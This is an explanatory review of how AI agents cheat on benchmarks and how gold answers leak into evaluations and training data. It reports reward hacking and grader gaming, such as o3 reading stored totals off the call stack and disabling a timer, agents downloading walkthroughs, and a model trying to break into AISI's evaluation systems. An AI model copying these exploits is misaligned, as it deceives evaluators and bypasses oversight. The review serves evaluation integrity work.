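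Other flaws in KernelBench let kernels fool the scorer without revealing an answer, and running the tested kernel first would not fix them. Some kernels run part of their work where the timer does not measure it, and others call an existing library when the task is to write new GPU code. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write kernels. They report that a model can also trick the harness by copying the original code, and they added strict rule-based checks to prevent this. Zhu and colleagues describe an incorrect kernel that passed because the tests did not vary the input size enough to expose its error.

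Scoring code can have faults even when its developers are looking for them. *CompoundingKernel* reports that its scorer, for a time, accepted evaluations that had run fewer test cases than they should have.

### Sakana AI's correction

The Japanese company Sakana AI published exaggerated results partly because of a memory flaw. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, February 2025) presented a system that used language models to write and improve GPU kernels. It reported that the system matched or beat the original code on 186 of KernelBench's 250 tasks, with a median speedup of 1.52 times on those tasks and speedups of more than 50 times on a few.

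Halfacree (2025), in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, reported that Sakana had thrown out some of the AI CUDA Engineer's early results because the system had reused output from an earlier run of the original code, so the company already knew that it could cheat. Outside analysts then failed to reproduce the published speedups. Within days, Sakana announced that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases, as well as other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. The company apologised, said it had strengthened the evaluation harness and promised to revise the paper.

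Lange, Sun and colleagues showed how much such exploits could affect results in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (September 2025). A newer version of the system averaged a speedup of 3.13 times on 200 KernelBench tasks, but 1.49 times when they excluded the tasks they considered contaminated. Some kernels had false speedups of 50 to 120 times. A single false speedup of 100 times adds about 0.5 to a simple average over 200 tasks.

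"Contaminated" here covers many kinds of flawed task, so the drop from 3.13 to 1.49 does not measure the effect of the memory leak alone. In some KernelBench tasks, the correct output was the same for every input. One task converted a set of numbers into shares that add up to 1, then averaged them. With ten numbers, the average is always 0.1, so a kernel can return 0.1 without calculating anything. Excluding a flawed task also discards any genuine speedup the system achieved on it.

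### Automated searches for flaws

Reading scoring code by hand is slow, and evaluators have to repeat it whenever a benchmark changes. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) automates the work with BenchJack, which directs a coding agent to look for flaws. The agent first maps how the benchmark runs and scores submissions. It then searches for known types of flaw and builds an exploit to test whether the flaws it finds can raise the score. The exploit has to start the benchmark in the normal way and can use only information and actions available to a model during a test.

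Wang and colleagues derived eight types of flaw from past incidents, such as OpenAI's o3 inspecting the call stack, the list of functions a program is currently running. The last column of the table shows whether each flaw can reveal an answer or only affects the score.

| Type of flaw | What is wrong | What an agent could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the grader share an environment | Influence over the score, and any answers stored there |
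| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference solution | The answer |
| Remote code execution | The grader runs code that the agent controls | Influence over the score, and any answers the grader can read |
| Prompt injection | Text in a submission can sway a model that acts as judge | A higher score only |
| Weak string matching | The grader accepts wrong output that contains the right words | A higher score only |
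| Gaps in evaluation logic | The grader gives full marks for something easier than the task | A higher score only |
| Trust in untrusted output | The grader relies on results that the agent can alter | A higher score only |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has access that the task does not require | Depends on what the agent can reach |

The researchers applied BenchJack to ten benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench and OSWorld, which tests the use of a desktop computer. BenchJack reported 219 distinct flaws. Its exploits earned near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks without solving a task. On AgentBench, which combines several kinds of task, the exploit succeeded on less than 90% of the tasks.

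Only two of the main exploits relied on leaked answers, and both also used a weakness in the scoring. They targeted WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, and MLE-Bench, which tests machine-learning engineering. The main flaws in the other eight benchmarks were poor isolation, running the agent's code in the grader, and relying on output that the agent could change. In SWE-bench Verified, for instance, the tests run in an environment that the submitted patch can alter, and the grader accepts the results they report, so hiding the gold patch would not prevent the exploit.

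The number of flaws in a benchmark is a poor guide to how easily it can be exploited. Most of the 219 flaws affected either a single task or the entire benchmark, so a benchmark with one flaw that affects every task can be easier to exploit than one with twenty flaws that each affect a single task.

### Repairing the flaws

Wang and colleagues then asked a coding agent to patch the benchmarks. Nearly all the original exploits stopped working, but BenchJack found new ones in the patched versions. The patches more than halved the share of exploitable tasks on only four benchmarks, and SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench were still highly exploitable. Wang and colleagues attribute this to basic design choices, such as running the agent and the grader in the same place, which small code changes cannot undo.

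The researchers' repairs worked well on four of the benchmarks: AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. Up to three rounds of attack and repair lowered the share of exploitable tasks from near 100% to under 10%, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld.

Zero means that BenchJack found no further exploits, but some may remain. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, both attacked and repaired the benchmarks, so it may have missed the same flaws in both roles. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab similarly reports that new KernelBench exploits kept appearing after repairs and were often harder to detect. The lab recommends reading high-scoring kernels by hand even after they pass every automatic check.

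### Exploitable flaws and actual leaks

BenchJack's exploits show what a model could do, but they do not show that any published score depends on one. Yang and colleagues drew this distinction explicitly when they examined nine benchmark-agent pairs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public ranking of AI agents. For each pair, they asked whether the answers could have been in the training data, whether the agent could retrieve them during the test, and whether the harness had put them into prompts or grader inputs.

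They rated a channel as closed only if they had complete evidence that it was. None of the 27 channels met this standard. But they confirmed leaks in only four of the nine combinations, all through the harness or scaffold. Three were in the current versions of AssistantBench, SciCode and TAU-bench Airline, and one was in an earlier version of USACO.

Finding available answers is also much easier than proving that an agent used them. Yang and colleagues ran 40 web searches for 20 SWE-bench tasks and could reach the gold information directly in 7 searches and partly in another 23, but none of the searches involved the agents on the leaderboard.

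The available records often left it unclear whether a leak had occurred. Before discussing their ratings, two of the researchers agreed on 21 of the 27 channels but on only four of the nine judgements about actual incidents. The leaderboard's repair records listed 29 visits to copies of GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants, but the agent that made them was not the one being audited. Yang and colleagues therefore recorded the audited agent's status as unknown.

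## Reviews of what agents did during evaluation runs

Transcripts can provide evidence that an agent used a leak, which file inspections do not. If an agent downloads a published solution and submits it, its transcript contains the command, the downloaded page and the submission. By counting such runs, reviewers can estimate how often agents used a leak in a real evaluation, rather than in an experiment where someone planted one.

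### How CAISI searched its transcripts

CAISI had too many transcripts for people to read, so it had language models read them first. According to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), three different models reviewed each transcript. Each reviewer received:

- a rubric of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with examples of what to count and what to ignore, and a category for anything else
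- the full transcript, including the tool calls and their results
- the original score and the intended solution, such as the gold patch for a coding task.

The reviewer listed any cheating it detected, cited the relevant messages and gave its confidence on a scale from 1 to 10. It could also mark cases where the cheating had led directly to a successful solution. CAISI counted a detection if the average confidence was at least 5.

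Reviewers can be given the gold answer without causing a leak, because they are not the models under test. Having it also makes them more accurate, since a reviewer with the gold patch can tell whether an agent opened that patch or an unrelated change. For example, Claude Opus 4 looked at later commits in some SWE-bench Verified projects, but CAISI found no case where it opened the fix for the bug it was working on.

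People then checked every case of successful cheating that CAISI reported. Their checks removed false alarms but could not recover cases that the models had missed, so CAISI's rates are lower bounds.

### Flags and fixes found online

Cybench consists of 40 hacking challenges from past competitions. In each one, the agent has to find a secret string called a flag. Competitors often publish walkthroughs after a competition. CAISI identified three runs in which GPT-5 solved a challenge with the help of a flag or walkthrough from the web, and one in which o3 did. In one of the GPT-5 runs, the model downloaded a walkthrough, searched it for letters that occur in the competition's flags and submitted the match. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman report that agents succeeded through such solution contamination in 0.3% of Cybench logs.

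For SWE-bench Verified, the published rate was 0.1%. CAISI had left the internet open so that agents could install software, and o3 twice used it to read a newer version of the code it was supposed to fix. The logs covered five models, each run once on 498 tasks, so the rate reflects two cases in 2,490 runs. The rate was 0.4% for o3 (2 of 498 runs) and zero for the other four models.

The same review found that agents had passed another 0.2% of SWE-bench Verified runs and 4.8% of runs on a third benchmark, CVE-Bench, by gaming the grader, which involved no leaked answer. On CVE-Bench, for instance, an agent could crash a server with a flood of data instead of exploiting the particular software flaw the task called for.

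CAISI found that agents had discovered a Cybench solution string in a task's configuration file that had been left accessible to them, so blocking internet access would not have prevented every leak.

Unsuccessful attempts to cheat were much more common than successes. Every model tried to guess a Cybench flag on at least one task, for example by combining words from the challenge description, and none guessed correctly. A low rate of successful cheating can therefore mean that agents tried often but the test was hard to cheat on.

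### Cybench with newer models and a web search tool

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study from the security company Dreadnode, found far more cheating on Cybench. It tested 22 models on 23 of the benchmark's tasks. With a neutral prompt, the models passed 41.5% of their attempts, and 37.1% of those passes involved cheating. If the passes that involved cheating were counted as failures, the pass rate would be 26.1%.

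To compare this with CAISI's 0.3%, both rates need the same denominator. Passes that involved cheating made up 0.371 × 41.5%, or about 15%, of all of Dreadnode's runs with the neutral prompt. That is still about 50 times CAISI's rate, but Dreadnode used newer models and gave them a web search tool.

Dreadnode's review combined two detectors that make different mistakes. A language model read each transcript and classified every tool call. A program then searched for telltale patterns, such as the name of a hacking competition in a web query or a command that opened a flag file. The language model reconsidered every case where the two disagreed, and a person settled any that remained unresolved.

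The 15-point gap between the two pass rates is probably larger than the inflation caused by the detected cheating, since some models could have solved some of those tasks without cheating. A run also counted as cheating if the agent passed after looking for the answer in a forbidden place, which doesn't prove that it used what it found.

Dreadnode also repeated the tasks with prompts that forbade cheating. Under the strictest wording, which threatened automatic failure, the share of runs with successful or attempted cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. The remaining cheating relied less on web searches and more on probing the test environment. In four models, an anti-cheating prompt increased cheating.

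### Test tasks in an official agent's prompt

A transcript review can also uncover a passive leak, because a transcript includes the prompt. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes one in TAU-bench Airline, a benchmark that tests agents on requests from an airline's customers. The benchmark's official code came with a "few-shot" agent, whose prompt includes worked examples of how to handle such requests. The examples should have come from outside the test, but the file that supplied them contained test tasks.

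The researchers found this with Docent, a tool that uses a language model to find transcripts matching a written description of a behaviour. They had run 21,730 trials on nine benchmarks for their public leaderboard, and gave Docent 2,184 transcripts from four of them, including 550 from TAU-bench. For each benchmark, they wrote a description of cheating. The TAU-bench description covers leaked answers, hidden tests and tampering with the grader, and its example is an agent that passes by using leaked data in a few-shot prompt.

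By then the researchers had spent about $1,000 on runs with the few-shot agent. They removed all its benchmark results from their analysis but kept those of a general-purpose agent they had also tested on TAU-bench.

The amount by which the leak inflated the scores is unknown because the scores were discarded and the agent was not rerun with clean examples. The leak did not make the agents reliable. In one affected transcript, Claude Opus 4.1 charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer with a budget of $1,000.

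Kapoor and colleagues conclude that automated log analysis is essential, because an evaluator who looked only at final scores would never have caught the leak. They are right, but a simple text comparison between the examples and the test tasks would have caught it before the first run. Nobody seems to have made that comparison, perhaps because the file came from the benchmark's developers.

### Answers that agents saw but may not have used

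Kapoor and colleagues also found eight cases in which an agent working on AssistantBench, a benchmark of web research tasks, came across a gold answer in a copy of the dataset on Hugging Face or in a paper on the preprint site arXiv. The researchers tested the agents on AssistantBench's public tasks because the official leaderboard uses a private set.

The transcripts do not clearly show cheating in all eight cases. In one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the answer on Hugging Face and went on working without it. In another, GPT-4.1 found the answer in a summary of a paper and decided to solve the task itself. Both models were exposed to the answer, but there is no clear sign that either used it.

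Reviews of what an agent did do not prove that a leaked answer had no effect. Suppose an agent sees the leaked answer "1904" to a question about a lighthouse, then researches the question. It may stop as soon as it finds a source that gives 1904, when it might otherwise have settled on a wrong year. A reviewer can see that the agent kept working, but cannot tell what it would have submitted without seeing the answer.

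### Agents submitted with the answers

On an open leaderboard, outside developers submit results for their own agents, and some developers have supplied the agent with solutions or tests. Terminal-Bench names three submissions in which an agent received this kind of help:

- OpenBlock's agent, OB-1, carried encrypted solutions inside its program file. The organisers removed it from the leaderboard, and OpenBlock publicly apologised.
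- QuantFlow's agent, Pilot, uploaded each task's folder of tests during its setup. QuantFlow said this was an accident caused by the way it had adapted its own automated testing code. The organisers removed the submission and invited the company to resubmit.
- ForgeCode's agent starts each task by writing a file of notes called `AGENTS.md`. In several trials, it downloaded the solution from the internet and put it in this file. The organisers changed the scores of those trials to zero.

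OpenBlock had changed the time limits in an earlier submission. It said it had not known this was against the rules. Longer time limits give an agent an advantage but no information about the answer.

QuantFlow's explanation is plausible, because a program that copies a whole task folder could include the tests by accident. It is much harder to encrypt solutions and store them in an agent unintentionally. The scores were invalid either way, but the explanations matter for deciding whether a company may resubmit.

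The organisers now require a transcript for every passing trial, and a judge agent will review each one. Submitters can challenge its findings. The organisers also plan to publish the judge so that developers can check their results before uploading them.

These rules should catch agents that openly download a solution, as ForgeCode's did. They are weaker against an agent like OB-1. If the agent's own program writes the transcript, the program can decrypt a stored solution without recording that step, and the transcript would show only the agent writing the right commands. Publishing the judge also helps dishonest developers, who can keep changing a submission until the judge accepts it.

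Terminal-Bench scores can also be too low. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. Repairing them raised scores by up to 12 percentage points across 19 agents, though the ranking stayed nearly the same.

### An answer taken from the grader

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, a June 2025 post by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, describes an agent that took the answer from the grader. The task was to write a fast GPU kernel that calculates running totals, turning the list 3, 8, 5 into 3, 11, 16. The grader had to calculate the correct totals to check the kernel's output.

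OpenAI's o3 wrote a program that worked as follows:

1. The grader calculates the correct totals and keeps them in memory.
2. The grader calls o3's program and starts timing it.
3. The program searches the call stack and finds the grader's stored totals.
4. The program returns those totals as its own result.

The program had also disabled the command that makes a timer wait for the GPU to finish its work. It therefore appeared almost infinitely fast and perfectly accurate. Taking the stored totals was answer leakage, and disabling the command was grader gaming.

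The program o3 wrote contained code to look for the right answer, whereas the do-nothing kernels in KernelBench can receive it by accident. If that code found no stored totals, the program ran a real GPU kernel, so an ordinary user might have received correct results but not the advertised speed.

This case was easy to recognise because o3 described the trick in a code comment. When METR asked o3 ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, it answered "no" every time.

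METR found cheating in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST tasks and roughly 30% of its runs on RE-Bench tasks. One possible reason for the difference is that agents could read the entire scoring function on RE-Bench. These figures include many cases in which no answer leaked, such as runs where the agent replaced the grader with a function that always reports a perfect score.

### Scoring a model after its transcripts reveal cheating

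After reviewers find a leak, they have to decide how to score the affected runs. This decision was the main issue in METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. It also used exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

METR summarises a model's ability as a time horizon. A time horizon of two hours means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take skilled people two hours. METR (2026) calculated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon in three ways:

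| Treatment of runs with detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | – |

None of these figures estimates how the model would perform with the channels closed. Counting the cheating runs as failures assumes the model would have failed all of those tasks without cheating. This is probably too harsh, since Cursor's rerun suggests that Claude Opus 4.8 could have written about three-quarters of the fixes it looked up. Counting the runs as successes assumes the model could have solved all of the tasks honestly. Leaving them out avoids both assumptions, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate.

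METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. A better one would require a closed-channel rerun.

### Attempts to cheat in 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has also examined how often models try to cheat. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, covers cybersecurity tasks in which a model must find a flag while keeping to certain rules. A language model monitored the transcripts for actions that broke the rules or went beyond the scope of the task. AISI tested the monitor against cheating examples that people had identified, but it may still have missed some cases. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

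| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

These figures don't measure how often answers leaked, because they include failed attempts and forbidden actions that don't necessarily reveal an answer, such as attacking a system that was not the target. Other common actions were direct attempts to obtain an answer, such as searching the internet for solutions or probing the evaluation software.

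AISI has people read transcripts for all the capability evaluations it publishes. To the best of its knowledge, no published result includes undetected cheating. This assurance depends on the reviewers recognising leaks, since AISI would not know about any they missed.

Some attempts went well beyond opening a misplaced file. In one test, AISI accidentally gave a model an impossible task. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, and this set off a security alert. The Decoder also mentions that OpenAI's models tried to hack Hugging Face to get a benchmark's solution.

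Hamin and Edelman warn that cheating may become a larger threat if more capable models are better at finding new ways to cheat. AISI found no clear relationship between how capable a model was and how often it tried to cheat. Both can be true, because a more capable model could succeed more often or leave fewer traces without trying more often.

Cheating rates for the latest models come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker that the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

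Gray Swan's definition is much wider than answer leakage. It includes tampering with a scorer and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one example, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using. The rates show that current models differ greatly in how often they take improper shortcuts. They don't measure how often leaked answers raised the models' benchmark scores.

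### Use that leaves no visible action

Reviewers found most of the cases above because an agent took a visible action, such as downloading a walkthrough or opening a configuration file. A model can use a passive leak, such as the year in the lighthouse photograph's file name, without taking any action, so its transcript may look the same as that of a model that already knew the date.

A model's written reasoning often does not reveal where its answer came from. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87% of the cheating cases in AISI's analysis, because the model determines when to reason in writing. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cases. AISI's monitor could still detect these cases because the transcript included the actions.

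Asking a model afterwards whether it cheated is not a reliable alternative to reviewing what it did. AISI found that models did not consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat, and that they described these attempts as wrong less than half the time.

Outside reviewers may not have access to a model's full reasoning. To check o3's reasoning, METR had to send its detection program to OpenAI, which ran it on 2,752 of METR's past queries. OpenAI returned the 15 most suspicious cases and 10 chosen at random from the rest. METR confirmed that the flagged cases contained reasoning about cheating, but a random sample of 10 is too small to show much about how many the program missed.

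### Components outside the transcript

A transcript records what the agent received and did, but it may not show how other components prepared what the agent received. With the filter that keeps only passages containing "1904", a reviewer would have to compare the kept passages with the discarded ones to discover that the filter had used the gold answer.

Reviews can also miss what the agent's own software does. OB-1's program file contained encrypted solutions, and QuantFlow's agent uploaded the tests during setup. If logging starts only when the model receives its first message, a reviewer may never see this preparation. Terminal-Bench therefore also runs automatic checks for altered settings and relies on its users to report suspicious submissions.

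### Errors by reviewers

Reviewers also miss leaks that are plainly visible in a transcript. METR compared two ways of finding suspicious RE-Bench runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet: reading the runs with unusually high scores and having a language model monitor the transcripts. Both methods found the same two real cases of cheating. The monitor found two more but missed one that turned up among the high-scoring runs.

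The monitor caught two of the three cases found through high scores. If it caught two-thirds of all cases, its four detections imply a total of six. METR found five, which would suggest that about one case escaped both methods. This estimate is rough because it relies on very few examples and assumes that the methods miss cases independently. Both may well miss the same subtle cases, so the true number could be higher.

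False alarms are easier to measure than missed cases, because a person only has to read the transcripts that the model flagged. Kapoor and colleagues did this for three of their Docent descriptions and found that 87% to 100% of the flags were correct. They did not measure missed cases, which would have required people to read many long transcripts that Docent had not flagged. None of the three descriptions concerned cheating, so the accuracy of the search that found the eight AssistantBench cases is uncertain.

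Reviewers may also disagree about which behavior to count. In one METR task, agents often assumed that the answers to some programming problems were stored nearby and wrote code to read them, but no such answers existed. METR counted this as cheating because training might have instilled the habit. A reviewer looking for answer leakage would not count it, since no information about the answers could reach the agent.

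Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, argues that both human inspection and language-model judges can be unreliable. Efroni instead plants shortcuts in Terminal-Bench tasks so that a program can detect when an agent takes one. Evaluators still need people or models to find any other shortcuts.

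## Leaks into training data and rewards

Developers often train new models on transcripts of earlier agents, so a gold answer in an evaluation record can leak into a new model. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, found records containing gold answers in the public archive of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL). Of 2,334 agent records from TAU-bench Airline, 68% listed the grader's actions as if the agent had taken them.

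### The grader's actions in the agent's record

TAU-bench Airline gives an agent tools for reading and changing a simulated airline's database. The grader checks whether the agent left the database in the same state as the gold actions would have. The grader's actions enter the record as follows:

1. The agent calls a tool. A function in the environment carries out the call and adds it to a list of actions.
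2. When the conversation ends, the grader resets the database.
3. The grader sends the gold actions through the same function, which adds them to the same list.
4. The grader compares the two final states and assigns the reward.
5. HAL saves the list as the agent's actions.

Suppose a customer wants to cancel a booking. The agent looks up the booking and then transfers the customer to a human, but the gold solution is to look up the booking and cancel it. The saved list then reads "look up, transfer, look up, cancel", and it doesn't show that the last two actions came from the grader. The agent's score is unaffected because the agent had finished before the grader replayed the solution. The answer leaks only if someone later trains a model on the saved list.

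Deleting the end of each list would not remove all the gold actions. When HAL's general-purpose agent transferred a customer, the harness added a closing message after the grader had run, so the gold actions were in the middle of the list. Liu's first audit looked for them only at the end and missed 73 records. A second audit compared each list with the tool calls in the model's raw output and attributed every unmatched action to the grader.

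A further test supports this method. For records with at least two gold actions, Liu replayed the saved list and checked whether it produced the recorded reward. It did in 70% of cases, and in 92% after Liu removed the grader's actions.

Liu reported the problem on 3 September 2026. Within five weeks HAL's maintainers had reproduced it and posted a warning to users to strip out the reference actions. By early November they had not changed the archived files, and copies that people had already downloaded still contain the reference actions without a warning.

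### What a model could learn from these records

Liu did not train a model on the archive, so its effect on a model can only be inferred. A model that imitated the cancellation record would learn to keep changing bookings after handing the customer to someone else. In 58 records the agent made no tool calls, yet the list contains the complete gold sequence, including any booking numbers that a real agent would have had to look up. A model trained on such records could also learn to use details it had not obtained, for example by inventing plausible booking numbers.

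The model could also memorize the solutions. The benchmark has only 50 airline tasks, so training on their gold actions would contaminate any later test on the same tasks. The archive still contains runs of the few-shot agent, whose results HAL withdrew because the agent's prompt contained test tasks.

Developers usually keep only successful runs for training, but here that would make the contamination worse by keeping contaminated records and discarding many clean ones. A run can earn a reward only if the grader scores it, and scoring adds the gold actions. Many of the clean records come from runs that were never scored, because HAL's general-purpose agent often ended its conversations in a way that did not trigger grading. The archive recorded these runs as failures, but Liu found 23 ungraded runs in which the agent had solved a task that required a change to the database.

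### Explanations written with the answer in view

Some training methods show a model the answer on purpose, whereas HAL's archive leaked gold actions by accident. In 2022 Zelikman, Wu, Mu and Goodman introduced STaR, which trains a model on its own explanations. The model tries to explain and answer each question, and STaR keeps the explanations that end in the gold answer. If the model gets a question wrong, STaR adds the gold answer to the prompt as a hint, and the model writes another explanation. STaR then trains the model on the question and the new explanation, without the hint.

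The hint provides training examples for questions that the model could not otherwise solve. But a correct final answer is weak evidence of good reasoning when the prompt contains that answer. If the prompt says that the lighthouse at Port Ellery changed to electric light in 1904, the model might write that the harbour board bought a generator in 1903 and installed it the following year. The model made up the generator, but the explanation passes the filter because its final answer is 1904. Training on it would teach the model to make up supporting facts.

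The same hint does less harm in arithmetic. A model given the hint that 17 × 23 = 391 can write 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 3 = 51 and 340 + 51 = 391. These steps all follow from the question, so a model without the hint could learn to produce them.

*One Symptom, Three Levers* draws the same distinction for privileged information in general: it helps only if the student can reconstruct it at test time. The review takes this criterion from robotics. In one experiment, a driving program with only a camera learned successfully from a teacher that knew the exact layout of the scene, because it could recover that layout from the camera image. Other researchers showed that imitation produces poor results when the teacher acts on information the student cannot observe.

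### A teacher that has seen the solution

In on-policy self-distillation, the teacher copy of the model can see the solution as it reads the student copy's attempt. At each position, the teacher assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. *Leaky Students* (2026), a study of whether outsiders can identify a model's training records, explains that training never directly rewards the student for producing the reference answer, which affects the student only through the teacher's probabilities.

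Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled RLVR*, show mathematically why the student can never fully match such a teacher. They divide the average gap between teacher and student into two parts:

total gap = gap that training can close + I(Y; R | X, earlier tokens)

Here Y is the next token, R is the reference solution and X is the question. The last term, a conditional mutual information, is the information the solution gives the teacher about the next token beyond what the student already has.

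Suppose a geometry problem has two equally good solutions, one that starts by drawing a line and one that starts with an equation. The dataset contains one of them, and the student has no information about which. The teacher gives a 90% probability to the first step of the solution it was given. The student does best by giving each first step 50%, which leaves a gap of 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits at that step.

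Training nevertheless keeps pushing the model to close this gap, which it can do by memorizing which solution goes with which question. The pushes towards particular solutions cancel out when averaged over all possible solutions. But each update uses only a few examples, and Yang and colleagues argue that the effects accumulate during training.

This happened when they trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a model that reads text and images, on difficult reasoning problems. The model began to cite a solution that was not in its prompt. In one response, it worked out an answer and then objected that "the reference solution says 'No'". Such leaks became steadily more common over 100 training steps, while accuracy on validation questions peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then fell.

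This leak was accidental, so it is evidence of what can happen in ordinary training. The timing alone does not prove that leakage caused the fall in accuracy, because too much training on a narrow set of problems can have the same effect. But Yang and colleagues also compared three versions of the method, and the versions that leaked more lost accuracy faster.

Self-distillation still helped slightly in their main comparison, averaging 52.5% on five benchmarks, compared with 51.5% for the untrained model and 53.9% for ordinary reinforcement learning. It did worse in *CEPO* (2026), scoring below the untrained model on four of five benchmarks.

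Yang and colleagues' own method scored 56.2%. It uses the reward to decide whether to make an attempt more or less likely, and the teacher only to decide how much each token counts, so the solution can change the size of an update but not its direction.

### What to show the teacher

In *One Symptom, Three Levers*, Yu and colleagues compared different kinds of privileged information by training a weaker model with a stronger teacher and testing the student on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions. The student scored 63.0% when the teacher had no extra information. Giving the teacher only the final answer lowered the student's score to 59.5%, while giving it step-by-step hints raised the score to 71.3%.

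The review also describes experiments by Kaur and colleagues on models that reason at length before answering. Self-distillation with privileged information lowered their accuracy by up to 17% in relative terms. A teacher that has the answer doesn't need to write "wait" or "maybe", so the student learns to stop writing them, even though it lacks the answer and needs to pause and reconsider. The same information helped models that reason more briefly.

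A higher average score can hide a drop in the number of problems a model can solve with repeated attempts. In an experiment by Nicolicioiu and colleagues, self-distillation raised a model's success rate on a single attempt from 71.9% to 73.4%, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 83.6% to 78.5%. The model became more reliable on problems it could already solve but found fewer rare solutions. Most of this research tests models with at most a few billion parameters on mathematics, so larger models may behave differently.

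Some of the benefit may not come from the solution. *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (2026) cites two studies that found gains even when the teacher did not have a solution to the particular problem. A fair test therefore needs a control in which the teacher has no solution or an unrelated one.

*Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* shows how training on another agent's actions can be sound. The researchers gave a teacher the tool calls a stronger model had used to solve customer-service tasks from TAU-bench's retail section. They trained on 500 tasks, then tested the student without any help on 115 other retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Their main method outperformed the usual practice of supervised training followed by reinforcement learning, even when that practice also used the stronger model's written reasoning.

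The tool calls here resemble the gold actions in HAL's archive, but the teacher received them clearly labeled as help, and the student learned to act without them. The student could also get much of the missing information by asking the customer and using its tools. It was also tested on new tasks, where memorized training solutions would not have helped.

### Label names in synthetic patents

Synthetic training data can leak labels as well as solutions. In *When Does Synthetic Patent Data Help?*, Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2026) used language models to write technical texts for training a classifier to assign patents to any of 64 categories of assistive technology, such as "Cochlear Implants". The prompts named each text's intended categories, so the texts might repeat those names and the classifier might learn to look for them.

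The smallest training set had 165 real patents. A classifier trained on these alone had an F1 score of 0.120, where 1 means that it assigned every label correctly. Adding synthetic texts raised the score to 0.702. Yousefiramandi and Cooney then checked whether label names explained the gain:

- Replacing the names with a placeholder in the training and test texts lowered the score from 0.702 to 0.654.
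- Removing the names from the instructions and generating new texts lowered it from 0.693 to 0.593 in a matched comparison.
- Leaving the six broadest categories out of the evaluation preserved 96% to 97% of the gain.
- Categories whose names were more common in synthetic texts than in real ones did not gain more than other categories.

They conclude that repeated label names are not the main reason for the gain. This is convincing for the jump from 0.120 to 0.702, but most of that jump came from the number of training examples. When they repeated the 165 real patents until the training set was as large as the one with synthetic texts, the classifier scored 0.678, so the synthetic texts added only 0.024.

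The scores of 0.654 and 0.593 are both below 0.678, so the checks do not show that this small benefit survives without the names. They do not rule it out either, because masking also removes words that real patents legitimately contain, and the classifier trained on repeated patents could still use those words. A second classifier, ModernBERT, provides some evidence that the benefit could survive. It scored 0.417 on texts generated without the names in the instructions and 0.354 on repeated patents, although the numerical settings of the two runs may have differed.

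The second check also left the examples in the prompts unchanged. These were real patents from the target categories, so the language model could still copy category names or closely related phrases from them.

### Rubric criteria that repeat the question

A reward can leak part of the answer if the grader checks for something that the question already states. For tasks with no single correct answer, graders often use a rubric, a list of criteria that a good response should meet. In *PaperGym*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used research papers to build 20,000 tasks in which a model writes a research plan. They wanted to avoid criteria that a model could meet by paraphrasing the question. Such a criterion might check whether the plan avoids labelled images when the question already asks for a method that needs none.

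They therefore wrote each question from a paper's goal and background, and the reference answer from its method and experimental design. They then used the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash to check whether each criterion could be inferred directly from the question.

| Dataset | Criteria inferable from the question |
|---|---|
| PaperGym-20k | 3.7% |
| HealthBench | 11.9% |
| RubricHub Science | 17.4% |
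| ResearchQA | 19.2% |
| ResearchPlanGen-ML | 31.3% |
| ResearchPlanGen-ArXiv | 34.1% |

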